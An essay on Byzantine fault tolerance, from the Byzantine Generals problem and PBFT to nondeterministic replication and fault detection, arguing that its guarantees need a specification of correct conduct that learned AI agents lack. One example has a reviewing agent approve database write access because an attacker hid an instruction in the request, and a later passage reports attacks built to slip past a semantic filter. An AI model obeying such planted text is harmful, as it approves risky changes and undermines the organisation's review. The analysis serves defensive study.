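# Why Byzantine fault tolerance depends on a specification of correct behavior

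## What Byzantine fault tolerance promises, and to whom

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to reach a common decision and act on it even when some of them behave arbitrarily. A faulty computer may crash, send corrupted data, send "yes" to one computer and "no" to another, or follow an attacker's instructions. Blockchains and some aircraft control systems depend on this ability. The computers are called nodes (or processors, replicas, or parties), and the protocol is the program that determines what each node sends and when. The guarantees are theorems of roughly this form: if at most f of the N nodes depart from the protocol, the remaining nodes all reach the same decision.

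A Byzantine fault tolerance theorem depends on the protocol because the protocol determines which nodes count as faulty, and therefore whether their number exceeds the tolerated limit f. This dependence is easy to overlook with ordinary software, where somebody has always written the program down, but more noticeable when the nodes are trained AI systems, for which nobody has written such a program.

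The problem came out of work at SRI International in California on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft. Engineers generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that they are not. If processors synchronize their clocks by exchanging readings and taking the average, a faulty processor that reports the same wrong time to everyone does limited harm, since they all still compute the same average. But if it reports different times to different processors, their averages differ, and further rounds of voting do not always fix this.

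The name came two years later, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Lamport has since explained that the dining philosophers problem had received more attention than it deserved because it was told as a cute story. The generals were Albanian until a colleague remarked that Albanians outside Albania might object.

### The generals and their traitors

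Several divisions of an army camp around an enemy city. Each division has its own general, the generals can communicate only by messenger, and after observing the enemy they must settle on a common plan. Some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues want an algorithm that secures two conditions:

- **A.** All loyal generals decide on the same plan.
- **B.** A few traitors cannot bring the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan.

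Condition A is precise. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" calls condition B "hard to formalize", because it would require saying exactly what a bad plan is, and adds that "we do not attempt to do so". The paper instead considers how the generals reach their decision. Each general i sends an observation, v(i), to the others. If all loyal generals hold the same list v(1), …, v(n) and combine it by the same method, they arrive at the same plan, which satisfies condition A. For condition B, the paper requires a robust method, such as a majority vote. When the only choices are attack and retreat, a few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case, the paper argues, neither choice can be called bad.

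The remaining problem is to give every loyal general the same list. Each entry comes from a single sender, so "The Byzantine Generals Problem" studies one sender at a time, a commander who sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. It sets two requirements, called the interactive consistency conditions.

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

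To solve the original problem, each general takes a turn as commander, with the order "use v(i) as my value".

The simplest algorithm that copes with a traitor is OM(1), where OM stands for "oral messages". The sender fully controls the content of an oral message, so a traitor can misreport anything. The algorithm still relies on messages arriving as sent, and on receivers being able to tell who sent each one and notice when an expected message fails to come. With four generals, it has three steps. First, the commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. Each lieutenant then relays the order to the other two. Finally, each lieutenant obeys the majority of the three reports received, one direct and two relayed, or retreats if there is no majority. A missing message counts as "retreat".

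In one run, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who claims to have heard "retreat". In another, all three lieutenants are loyal, but the commander is a traitor who sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2.

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Heard from commander | Heard from the other two | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
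| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat, attack | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |
| Commander | 3 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |

When a lieutenant is the traitor, each of the two loyal lieutenants receives the real order twice and the false one once, so both obey the real order. When the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants compare the same three reports and so make the same decision, even though Lieutenant 2 has to attack after receiving an order to retreat. That outcome satisfies IC1, and IC2 does not apply because the commander is disloyal.

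For m traitors, the algorithm calls itself and needs at least 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that no algorithm using oral messages can work with fewer. For a system of N nodes with f traitors, the requirement is N ≥ 3f + 1, so tolerating one traitor takes four nodes and tolerating two takes seven. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit for the problem of the commander's order.

### What makes a general loyal

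Lamport and colleagues write that loyal generals "will all do what the algorithm says they should", while traitors may do anything. This definition of loyalty depends only on what a general does, not on his motives. A general who loves the empire but forgets to relay an order counts as a traitor, while one who relays every order faithfully is loyal even if he privately hopes for defeat.

Later authors dropped the military vocabulary and kept the definition. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990), a component is faulty once its behavior is "no longer consistent with its specification". In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), a node is non-faulty if it follows the algorithm and no attacker can forge its signature. *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) puts broken, misconfigured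 and malicious nodes into one class, because they all deviate arbitrarily from their specification, and puts selfish nodes, which deviate for their own benefit, into another. An honest node, then, follows its assigned protocol, while a Byzantine node may depart from it in any way, including by sending conflicting messages to different receivers, which is called equivocation.

A processor can be honest in this sense and still hold an inaccurate value. In the version of the problem by Pease and colleagues, each processor holds a private value, such as a sensor reading, and the algorithm must deliver every honest processor's value to all the others. If an honest processor's sensor reads ten degrees too high, the algorithm still succeeds once all the others have that reading.

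The promise also extends only to honest nodes. IC1 and IC2 describe what loyal lieutenants will do and guarantee nothing to traitors. The algorithm does not have to reveal who the traitors were, as Pease and colleagues note, so a successful run does not show how many there were. Only a comparison with the protocol can establish which nodes can count on agreement and whether the number of other nodes stayed within f, and without a protocol, the sentence "at most one of these four nodes is faulty" is neither true nor false.

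### What became of condition B

A majority vote satisfies condition B only if the loyal generals' opinions define what counts as a good plan. Suppose there are seven generals, two of them traitors, and the five loyal ones have all mistaken a full garrison for an empty one. The five vote to attack, and the traitors' votes don't change the result. The army attacks and is destroyed, even though IC1 and IC2 hold throughout.

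Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms can then guarantee only that every processor uses the same value. They recommend using several devices instead of one, such as redundant radars in a missile defense system. This helps if most of the radars are right, but the algorithm cannot check that either.

The same limit appears when the nodes run a whole service together. The usual technique is state machine replication. A state machine, in Schneider's tutorial, is a deterministic program that reads a stream of requests, updates its stored state and sometimes produces output. Several nodes run copies of it from the same starting state. If all honest copies receive every request and process them in the same order, they give the same answers, and a client can outvote the faulty copies.

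Castro and Liskov built a Byzantine-fault-tolerant networked file system that ran only 3% slower than the standard version without replication. It uses 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate up to f faulty ones. A client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas return it, since at least one of them must be nonfaulty. But a faulty client with permission to write can still put garbage into a shared file, and every nonfaulty replica will store it. Castro and Liskov use access control to limit who can write, but this doesn't specify what counts as garbage.

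In research on consensus, the general problem of deciding on one value, the missing requirement is called validity. Agreement requires that no two honest nodes decide differently, and termination requires that each of them eventually decides. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) points out that a protocol in which every node always outputs the same preset value meets both requirements and is useless. The paper asks "what is a reasonable decision?", which is condition B again, and answers formally with a function that takes the honest nodes' proposals and returns the set of admissible decisions. Under strong validity, the classic choice, if all honest nodes propose v, then v is the only admissible decision. Weak validity imposes this only when no nodes are faulty.

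Strong validity is rather weak in practice because it constrains the decision only when all honest nodes propose the same value. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nodes that must agree on the temperature of a room. Suppose the honest thermometers read 20.9, 21.0 and 21.1 degrees. If a Byzantine node proposes 60 degrees, strong validity allows the nodes to decide on it. A stricter condition, convex validity, keeps the decision within the range of the honest readings. This works for thermometers but makes no sense for an election in which the numbers stand for candidates.

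One can also require that the decision be some honest node's own proposal, but then the group needs more than m × f nodes to tolerate f faulty ones, where m is the number of possible values. With a hundred possible values, tolerating even one faulty node takes more than a hundred nodes. *What about validity* (2022), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains the theorem behind this bound.

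All of these conditions define an acceptable decision by what the honest nodes proposed. If every honest thermometer hangs over a radiator, the group can meet any of these conditions and still be wrong about the room's temperature. For the same reason, *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a protocol for language-model agents, separately scores whether the group's verdict matches a benchmark's reference answer and whether it matches the most common verdict among the honest agents. The two scores differ when the reference answer goes beyond what the agents' evidence supports.

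External validity judges decisions by a standard from outside the group. *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) introduced it because earlier protocols for choosing among many values "could decide on illegal values". The application supplies a yes-or-no check, and the nodes may decide only on a value that passes. The check typically tests whether the client signed the command; on a blockchain, it may also test whether somebody is trying to spend the same coin twice. Condition B is no longer hard to formalize where such a check exists and captures what the users care about, but many decisions have no such check.

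### Conduct, results and learned policies

OM(1) and a signature check are both specifications, in the sense that each is precise enough to settle whether something is correct. OM(1) specifies conduct by defining what a lieutenant should send next for any message it receives, while a signature check specifies which results are acceptable, regardless of how anyone produced them.

A specification of conduct can exist without a specification of results, and vice versa. The generals have complete rules for exchanging reports but no definition of a bad plan. A sorting service can have the reverse, since anyone can check that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order, without knowing how the service sorted them. Byzantine fault tolerance always needs a specification of conduct, at least for the messages and votes. Some applications can also provide a specification of results,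 and an honest node must then check results against it.

For most of the field's history, nodes ran programs that people had written, so a specification of behavior came with the software. A learned policy is instead a mapping from observations to actions that training produces. In a language-model agent, the observation is text, such as instructions, a log file or messages from other agents, and the action is more text or a tool command. The developers choose the training data and objective, but they do not write down what the agent ought to do for each input. One can observe how the agent responds to a request, but often there is nothing to compare the response with.

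Four such agents might review changes to a company's servers, where a change goes ahead if three approve it. Ordinary software implements the voting rules, so each agent signs one vote before a deadline and sends the same vote to everyone. The only instruction for the review itself is to approve changes that are safe and necessary. The agents then receive a request to give a backup job write access to the production database. One agent studies the access logs and approves. Another approves after reading only the title of the request. A third approves because an attacker has hidden a sentence in the request telling it to, and the fourth rejects the request.

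The third agent is not Byzantine under the written rules, because it broke none of them. Neither is the agent that read only the title, since no rule required it to open the logs. The company also hasn't defined "safe" for this database, so no test can show that the approval was a mistake. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) opens with a similar case and uses "honest" to mean compliant with the protocol, not correct. A group of four can tolerate one Byzantine node. This group has none under the voting rules, so the guarantee holds and every node will record the same approval. But the company cares about the review, and without a definition of a correct review, nobody can count the faulty reviewers and compare that number with f.

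## Where the proofs rely on honest nodes running a known program

The four reviewing agents had rules for voting but none for reviewing. The guarantees such a group keeps depend on where the proofs use the protocol. The standard proof assumes that an honest node never signs two conflicting votes, that no more than f nodes are Byzantine, and that honest nodes produce identical outputs from identical inputs. Each assumption relies on a different part of the protocol, and some parts are much easier to provide than others.

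### Two quorums share an honest node

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), one node acts as the primary and the others as backups. The primary gives each client request a sequence number and proposes the pair to the backups, which vote on it. Each vote is a signed message containing the sequence number, a short fingerprint of the request, and the number of the current view, the period in which a particular node is primary. A proposal passes when it gets matching votes from a quorum, a set of nodes large enough to settle the decision.

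Suppose there are N nodes, at most f of them faulty, and each quorum has q nodes. Any two quorums share at least 2q − N nodes, because their sizes add up to 2q and only N nodes exist. If 2q − N is greater than f, at least one of the shared nodes is honest.

With N = 7 and f = 2, PBFT uses quorums of five nodes. Any two quorums share at least 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 nodes, and at most two of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Suppose that, within one view, five nodes sign request A as number 12 and five nodes sign request B as number 12. Some honest node must then have signed both. But PBFT requires a node that has accepted one request under a given view and sequence number to refuse any other request under the same two numbers. Honest nodes follow this rule, so the two quorums cannot both exist.

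A quorum of four would be too small here, because two such quorums might share only one node, which might be Byzantine. A quorum of six would be too large, because two Byzantine nodes could stay silent and leave only five voters. In general, q can be at most N − f, so that the honest nodes can decide by themselves, and 2q − N must exceed f, so that any two quorums share an honest node. Both conditions can hold only if N is greater than 3f, so the minimum is 3f + 1 nodes.

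The argument uses the protocol only for its rule against signing two conflicting votes. The rule defines two votes as conflicting if they have the same view and sequence number but different requests. Votes from different views do not conflict, even if they assign the same number to different requests, and PBFT needs another round of voting, the commit phase, to ensure that a decision survives a change of primary.

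An ordinary program can enforce the rule by keeping a log of what it has signed. If a company routes a language model's votes through such a program, this part of the proof holds whatever the model writes. The rule is harder to guarantee if the model composes and sends the votes itself, since it may approve a request and then reject the same request when a colleague asks again.

### Counting the faulty nodes

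The proof also requires that at most f nodes be Byzantine. It assumes that a server follows its program until an attacker takes it over or its hardware corrupts something, and that the server counts toward f from then on. A learned policy is more likely to behave acceptably most of the time and unacceptably on occasional inputs that nobody can list in advance.

Suppose that each of seven nodes departs from the required behavior with probability 0.05 on any one decision, independently of the others. The number of faulty nodes then changes from decision to decision. The probability that it exceeds two is

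1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.0038,

or about 0.4%, which is roughly four decisions in every thousand. If an attacker controls one of the seven nodes, two errors among the other six are enough to pass the limit, and the probability rises to 3.3%. If an attacker controls two, a single error among the remaining five is enough, and the probability is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A group built to tolerate two attackers would thus lose its guarantee on more than one decision in five when two attackers are present.

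In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) do this kind of calculation for existing protocols. They find that a seven-node PBFT group with a 1% failure rate keeps its guarantees with probability 99.997%. Raising the rate to 5% makes it more than a hundred times as likely that more nodes will fail than the protocol can tolerate. They argue that every protocol should come with such a figure because any number of servers can fail at once. They also argue that operators can estimate failure rates from records that data centers already keep.

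This is sensible advice for disks, since a failed disk is easy to recognize. But somebody has to go through an agent's past reviews of server changes and mark the wrong ones to estimate its error rate. The 0.05 figure replaces the fixed list of Byzantine nodes with a probability, but it still depends on a standard for what counts as an error.

How one classifies the errors also matters. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design that takes a majority vote among language-model agents, treats model errors as crash faults and concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough. But a crashed node sends nothing, while a mistaken agent sends a wrong answer. 2f + 1 agents can still be enough for a different reason. If a trusted program counts the votes, f + 1 correct and matching answers will outvote f wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. Nodes that have to reach agreement among themselves without a trusted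 counter need 3f + 1.

When more than f nodes are faulty, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but the system won't necessarily fail. To split a seven-node PBFT group, three Byzantine nodes would have to sign request A together with two of the honest nodes and request B together with the other two. Three attackers could arrange this if one of them were the primary, but three nodes that have each made an unrelated mistake are unlikely to do it by accident.

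Frank and colleagues also show that a group can keep part of its guarantee with more than f faults. A group of five nodes officially tolerates one fault, but any two of its four-node quorums share three nodes, so its decisions remain consistent even with two Byzantine nodes, although it may stop making progress. At a 1% failure rate, it is less likely than the seven-node group to reach conflicting decisions.

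Independence is an assumption too, and a doubtful one for seven copies of the same model. Suppose instead that all the nodes err on the same 5% of decisions. Each node's error rate is still 0.05, but the chance of having more than two faulty nodes is different:

| Nodes under an attacker's control | Independent errors | Errors on the same decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 5% |
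| 2 | 22.6% | 5% |

Shared errors make a breach more likely with zero or one attacker, and less likely with two. A shared error is also worse when it happens, because all seven nodes are faulty at once and may well give the same wrong answer.

Castro and Liskov acknowledge that replication helps little when failures are strongly correlated. Frank and colleagues list causes of correlated failures in ordinary data centers, such as software updates that reach many machines at once and security flaws in a type of processor that every node uses.

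One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write a different program for each node. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested 27 versions that students wrote from one specification, and found that they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The shared specification may have contributed to the common mistakes. *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, notes that people often raise this possibility, but its author knows of no published study of it.

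### Honest answers have to match

Votes in PBFT match easily because every backup copies the fingerprint from the primary's proposal. Matching results are harder to get because each node computes its own. A client waits for f + 1 matching replies (three in the example), but these guarantee only that at least one honest node computed the result. Concluding that it is *the* correct result also requires knowing that every honest node would have computed the same one.

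PBFT therefore requires the service to be deterministic, meaning that the current state and the details of the operation completely determine the result and the next state. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) still defines state machine replication this way. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the assumption as implicit in the correctness proofs of PBFT and similar protocols, though Castro and Liskov state it outright. The same paper points out that two language-model agents may propose different actions that are both safe and useful, which the classical model does not allow for. According to the paper, the remaining options are to reduce the agent to a rigid script or to bypass the safety mechanism, and both are unsatisfactory.

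Even a file system can break the requirement that nodes be deterministic. It records when each file last changed, and if every node reads its own clock, the honest nodes will store slightly different times, so their states will diverge. PBFT avoids this by having the primary read its clock and attach the time to the request. The nodes then vote on the request and the time together.

A faulty primary could still attach a time from next week, so the backups check the value. Their check has to be deterministic as well, or honest backups would disagree about whether to accept. For services that need an accurate time, the primary instead collects signed readings from 2f + 1 nodes, and every node takes the median of the same list. With f = 2, at least three of the five readings come from honest nodes, so two false readings cannot push the median outside the range of the honest nodes' readings.

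This repair requires someone to write down what makes a proposed value acceptable. That is easy for a clock, but Zhao's *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications* gives an example where no such check can work. In an online card game, a faulty primary could generate the "random" numbers with a formula that an accomplice at the table also knows. Each number would look normal to the backups, because they cannot tell from a single number whether it was predictable. Zhao's protocol therefore collects contributions from 2f + 1 nodes and passes the whole set to the application at every node, so that the primary no longer chooses alone.

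### BASE and the four operating systems

Nodes that run different programs are less likely to share a bug, but their answers are also less likely to match. In *BASE* (2003), Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov extended PBFT to let each node run a different existing program for the same service.

The method begins with a common abstract specification, which describes the service as its clients see it and allows only one correct response to each operation. For each program, the developers write a conformance wrapper, a layer of code that translates between the program's behavior and the common specification. They also write functions that convert each program's stored data to a common form and back, so that a damaged node can recover using data from the others.

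BASE's main example was a file service based on NFS, a standard protocol for reading and writing files over a network. The standard was too loose because it lets each server choose its own identifiers for files. One server might label a file 17 and another 9043, and both would be correct. The BASE specification adds a fixed rule for assigning identifiers, and each wrapper keeps a table that translates between them and the server's own. The wrappers also sort directory listings alphabetically. Real disks would fill up at different moments, so the specification gives all the nodes the same imaginary disk capacity. A node accepts a timestamp proposed by the primary if it is later than the previous one and within a set distance of the node's own clock.

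Castro and colleagues ran the service on four machines with four operating systems: Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and FreeBSD. The test imitated software development by copying, reading and compiling about 200 megabytes of files. The replicated service took 1,662 seconds. OpenBSD, the slowest of the four, took 1,599 seconds by itself, and Linux, the fastest, took 338. The new code had 1,105 semicolons (the paper's measure of program size), compared with 17,735 in the parts of the Linux kernel that deal directly with the file system, NFS and the disk. The experiment showed that the method had acceptable overhead, but did not measure how many software faults the four different systems would mask.

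Much of Linux's speed came from violating the NFS standard by replying to clients before storing their data safely. It still worked as a replica because its early replies had the same content as those from the other systems, and comparing replies can reveal only violations that change their content.

The method requires somebody to understand how each program behaves toward its clients, a limit that matters more for learned policies than for file servers. Castro and colleagues thought this a mild requirement: "Implementations whose behavior we cannot model are unlikely to be of much use." That was reasonable in 2003, but people now widely use language models whose behavior nobody can describe at this level.

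They also warn that if the programs differ too much, the wrapper may end up implementing the entire specification. For the agents that review server changes, the common specification would have to define a single correct verdict for every request. A wrapper that could turn any review into that verdict would make the agent unnecessary.

### Sieve and the operations it discards

*Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) distinguishes three models for services that are not deterministic. In the modular model, the nodes treat the service as a black box and only compare its outputs. In what the paper calls the master-slave model, a leader makes the choices and the other nodes verify them. The third model is for services that need secret keys or secure random numbers.

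Their protocol for the black-box case is Sieve. With seven nodes and f = 2, it works as follows:

1. The leader sends an operation to all the nodes.
2. Each node executes the operation provisionally and returns a signed fingerprint of its result and new state.
3. The leader waits for 2f + 1 = 5 replies. If at least f + 1 = 3 of them match, it proposes that result, and otherwise it proposes to drop the operation.
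4. The nodes check the signatures behind the proposal and agree on it. Any node that computed something else adopts the agreed result.

A deterministic operation always passes, because at least three of the five replies come from honest nodes and those replies are identical. A result that passes came from at least one honest node. Sieve drops an operation only if at least two honest nodes computed different results, so Byzantine nodes cannot block an operation when the honest nodes agree on its result.

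When honest results differ, however, the Byzantine nodes can influence which one wins. Suppose that the five replies include three different honest results, X, Y and Z, and that the two Byzantine nodes know or can guess them. If both copy X, it gets three votes and passes. They can give Y or Z the majority in the same way, or answer something else and have the operation dropped. This does little harm if X, Y and Z are equally good. But if they are three agents' plans for repairing a database, the Byzantine nodes can pick the worst of the three.

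Cachin and colleagues designed Sieve for services that are nearly always deterministic, and state that it would not work for probabilistic functions. To see why, suppose all five replies are honest, and each node independently gives the most common answer with some fixed probability and otherwise gives an answer no other node gives. At least three replies match 99% of the time if that probability is 0.9, half the time if it is 0.5, and about 6% of the time if it is 0.2. Agents that write a paragraph of free text would rarely produce even two identical replies.

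The master-slave model can handle more variety. The leader sends its result with evidence, such as the random numbers it used, and the other nodes run a verification function that must return "true" exactly when the operation could properly have produced that result. For a program that uses random numbers, the other nodes can rerun it with the same numbers and compare results. They could in principle do the same with a language model, apart from numerical differences between machines, but a match would show only that the model ran as built.

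This approach usually requires access to the source code, and developers have to know where its choices arise. It has still proved attractive in practice. Sieve was written for Hyperledger Fabric, a platform for blockchains among known participants, but by November 2016 the project had chosen a master-slave design instead.

Replaying random numbers would put a service's secrets at risk, because if every node held the seed from which the secrets are derived, one Byzantine node could leak it. The cryptographic model addresses this problem. Cachin and colleagues have the leader produce random numbers with a verifiable random function, which also produces a proof that the leader computed the number from a fixed secret key and did not choose it freely. The leader can still leak what it knows. Alternatively, each node can hold a share of the key, so that no group of f or fewer nodes can use it.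 In both designs, the developers must specify which computation produces the number.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance with Non-Determinism, Revisited* (Huang and Duan, 2024) separates agreement on the order of operations from agreement on their results. In its system, Block-ND, the nodes first use an ordinary protocol such as PBFT to order a block of transactions. They then execute the block and compare fingerprints of the resulting state while the ordering of later blocks continues. If they agree on a state, at least one honest node computed it, and the others copy it. If they find no common state, they all return to the previous state and run the transactions individually, so that one irregular transaction doesn't make them discard all the others.

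In tests on up to 91 cloud machines, the second agreement reduced throughput by between 0.89% and 21%. Huang and Duan also tested the extreme case in which every honest node enters its own random value, and the agreement step still finished in about a second. But the nodes can finish without a common result from the operation. Block-ND guarantees only that deterministic operations will be carried out, and the nodes may agree that a nondeterministic one did not happen.

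Such differences arise even on platforms designed to exclude them. Huang and Duan cite an experiment with 36,295 contracts from the Ethereum blockchain, whose programming languages do not permit non-deterministic operations. When the experimenters ran the contracts on four versions of Ethereum's execution software, 1,275 executed sequences of instructions that differed between versions.

### Why "close enough" is not a substitute for equality

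Sieve and Block-ND compare fingerprints of answers, and changing one comma changes the fingerprint completely. Two agents that write "Approve, the logs look normal" and "Approved: logs look normal" therefore count as disagreeing. Accepting answers that are close enough seems like a natural alternative.

The proofs rely on the fact that equality is transitive. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, so equality sorts votes into separate groups. Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.5, 1.0 matches 1.4 and 1.4 matches 1.8, but 1.0 does not match 1.8.

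The failure breaks the argument about quorums. Suppose seven honest nodes each sign one number. Two report 1.0, three report 1.4, and two report 1.8. Five of the reports lie within 0.5 of 1.0, and five lie within 0.5 of 1.8, so both numbers have a valid quorum even though they do not match each other. The quorums share three honest nodes, as the proof requires, but each of those nodes supports both results with its single signature for 1.4.

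Rounding the numbers before comparing them restores transitivity, but nearly equal numbers can still round to different values. To the nearest 0.5, 1.24 rounds to 1.0 and 1.26 rounds to 1.5. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson proved in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that when different programs base decisions on comparisons of finite-precision numbers, nothing can guarantee consistent results. For example, if a valve should close at 100 degrees and two correct programs compute the temperature as 99.999 and 100.001, only one will close it.

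A tolerance can work if the nodes vote on a single proposed value, as they do with timestamps in BASE. Each node checks whether the primary's value is close enough to its own reading and signs at most one proposal. In the example, the three nodes at 1.4 could each sign 1.0 or 1.8, but not both, so the quorum argument holds again. However, the primary now has some choice over the value. It could propose 0.95, which is lower than any honest reading, and five honest nodes would still accept it. Someone has to decide how much of this leeway is harmless, which is not difficult for a file's timestamp.

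With text, it is much less clear what the tolerance should measure. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes that replicas of language-model agents should be close in meaning, as measured by a semantic distance, instead of identical. But meaning is no more transitive than numbers with a tolerance. Consider three instructions:

- Restart the database tonight, after the backup.
- Restart the database tonight.
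- Restart the database tonight, without waiting for the backup.

The first and third contradict each other, while the second is close to and compatible with both. An agent that wrote the second might support the first or the third, and its text does not show whether it had thought about the backup.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* tests how well such a distance works in practice. Its protocol uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and measures the difference between two texts as an angle. A group of at least 2f + 1 answers with the same verdict qualifies if all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of one central answer. Two answers in the group can be up to twice that far apart.

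To avoid forming two quorums, the protocol first gives all honest nodes the same set of answers. Each node then computes a central point from this set and rounds it, so that every honest node signs the same bytes. The proof that the signatures match assumes that the encoder gives the same numbers on every machine, so the protocol still requires a deterministic encoder.

In the experiments, the honest agents' explanations varied more than this radius allows. Their median distance from the center was 0.528 radians, but one in ten lay beyond 0.992. The experimenters also wrote attacks that kept the honest verdict and corrupted only the reasoning. These attacks' median distance was between 0.58 and 0.85 radians, depending on the type, and 90% of those designed to evade the filter fell inside the radius. A larger radius would have let in more attacks, and a smaller one would have excluded more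 honest answers.

A stricter output format reduced the spread of the honest answers about twentyfold while the attacks stayed as far from the center as before, so a radius could now separate the two. The agents could still reach their own verdicts, but the format specified in much more detail what an honest explanation should look like.

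## Which deviations can be detected and proved

The stricter output format helped because it gave the protocol more to compare each answer with. Research on fault detection has established the limits of such comparisons. Protocols such as PBFT mask faults, keeping Byzantine nodes from affecting the result without revealing which nodes are Byzantine. A detector instead lets faults happen and identifies a responsible node so the others can cut it off or repair it.

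Detecting faults takes fewer nodes than masking them. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel's *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* puts the number at f + 1 instead of 3f + 1, because one honest node with good evidence is enough and the honest nodes do not have to outvote the faulty ones. The paper also notes that detection comes too late to prevent irreversible damage, such as the deletion of every copy of an important document.

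### Correct with respect to an algorithm

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, asked which faults any detector could catch. General faults, they write, "cannot be defined without reference to an algorithm", whereas crashes can. Their definition of a correct node (an honest node, in the terms used so far) therefore starts from the algorithm assigned to it. The algorithm lists the messages the node can send and receive, its local inputs and outputs, its possible states and its starting state. It also includes a function α that takes the current state σ and the latest inputs I, and returns the next state and the outputs O:

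α(σₖ₋₁, Iₖ) = (σₖ, Oₖ)

A node is correct in a given run if some sequence of states, starting from the prescribed initial state, satisfies this equation at every step k. A single wrong output makes the node faulty. So does a missing output, because α also determines when the node must send something.

A node receives local inputs through what the paper calls a terminal, which can be any device that the other nodes cannot observe, such as a keyboard or a sensor. The other nodes see only messages. Since nodes sign their messages, the available evidence is proof that a particular node sent or received a particular message. The network may delay a message for any length of time but eventually delivers it.

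### A sum of 23 and a sum of 13

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov illustrate the problem with simple addition. Nodes F and H each send node D a number from 1 to 10. D adds the two numbers and sends the result to K. If K receives 23, somebody must have broken the rules, because the largest possible sum is 20. But K cannot tell who it was:

| F sends | H sends | True sum | D reports | Faulty nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
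| 18 | 5 | 23 | 23 | F |
| 7 | 16 | 23 | 23 | H |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | 23 | F and H |
| 7 | 5 | 12 | 23 | D |
| 12 | 5 | 17 | 23 | F and D |
| 81 | 19 | 100 | 23 | F, H and D |

K can ask D for the signed numbers it received. An honest D could, for example, produce a message in which F signed 18, which would prove F's fault. If D produces nothing, K can keep D under suspicion. How much D's report proves by itself also depends on the protocol's rules. The table assumes that D adds whatever it receives. If the protocol required D to reject numbers above 10, an honest D could never report 23, so that report alone would prove D's fault.

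Suppose instead that F sends 5, H sends 7, and D reports 13. D has broken the protocol, but the report alone doesn't prove it, because 13 would be the correct sum if F had sent 6. If F and H are honest and have D's signed receipts for 5 and 7, they can expose D. If they are working with D, they can tell K that they sent 6 and 7, and no honest node will ever have evidence of a fault.

### Four classes of faults

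Whether honest nodes can detect a fault depends on which runs remain possible given their evidence. Let P(A, E, X) be the set of runs that fit the evidence E and in which every node in the group X follows the algorithm A. Let C be a group of honest nodes that pool their evidence, and S the group of nodes they suspect. The evidence E⁺ covers only messages that nodes did send or receive, while E± also includes the knowledge that certain messages are missing. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that every fault belongs to exactly one of four classes:

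| Class | Condition | Example, with C = {K} |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | P(A, E±, all nodes) is not empty | K receives a false sum of 13 |
| Ambiguous | P(A, E±, all nodes) is empty, but P(A, E±, C ∪ S) is not | K receives 23 and suspects only D |
| Omission | P(A, E±, C ∪ S) is empty, but P(A, E⁺, C ∪ S) is not | K never receives a sum and suspects D, F and H |
| Commission | P(A, E⁺, C ∪ S) is empty | K receives 23 and suspects D, F and H |

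The condition for each kind of fault refers to the algorithm A that nodes are supposed to follow. A fault is non-observable if everything the honest nodes know is consistent with a run without any faults. It is ambiguous if they know that some node is faulty but the suspects could all be innocent. A commission fault leaves signed messages that the suspects could not all have sent or caused by following A. To establish an omission fault, the honest nodes would also have to know that a required message is missing.

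A detector must satisfy two requirements. Completeness means that after a fault, some honest node eventually accuses a node in S and never withdraws the accusation. Accuracy means that an honest node may suspect another honest node for a while but never accuses one permanently.

No detector can satisfy both requirements for non-observable faults. The proof compares two runs that look the same to the nodes in C. In the bad run, D reports 13 instead of 12, and F and H cover for it. In the good run, F really sent 6 and all the nodes are honest. However many questions the detector asks, the faulty nodes in the bad run can answer exactly as they would in the good run, so K receives the same messages in both. To satisfy both requirements, K would have to use those same messages to accuse somebody in the bad run and nobody in the good run.

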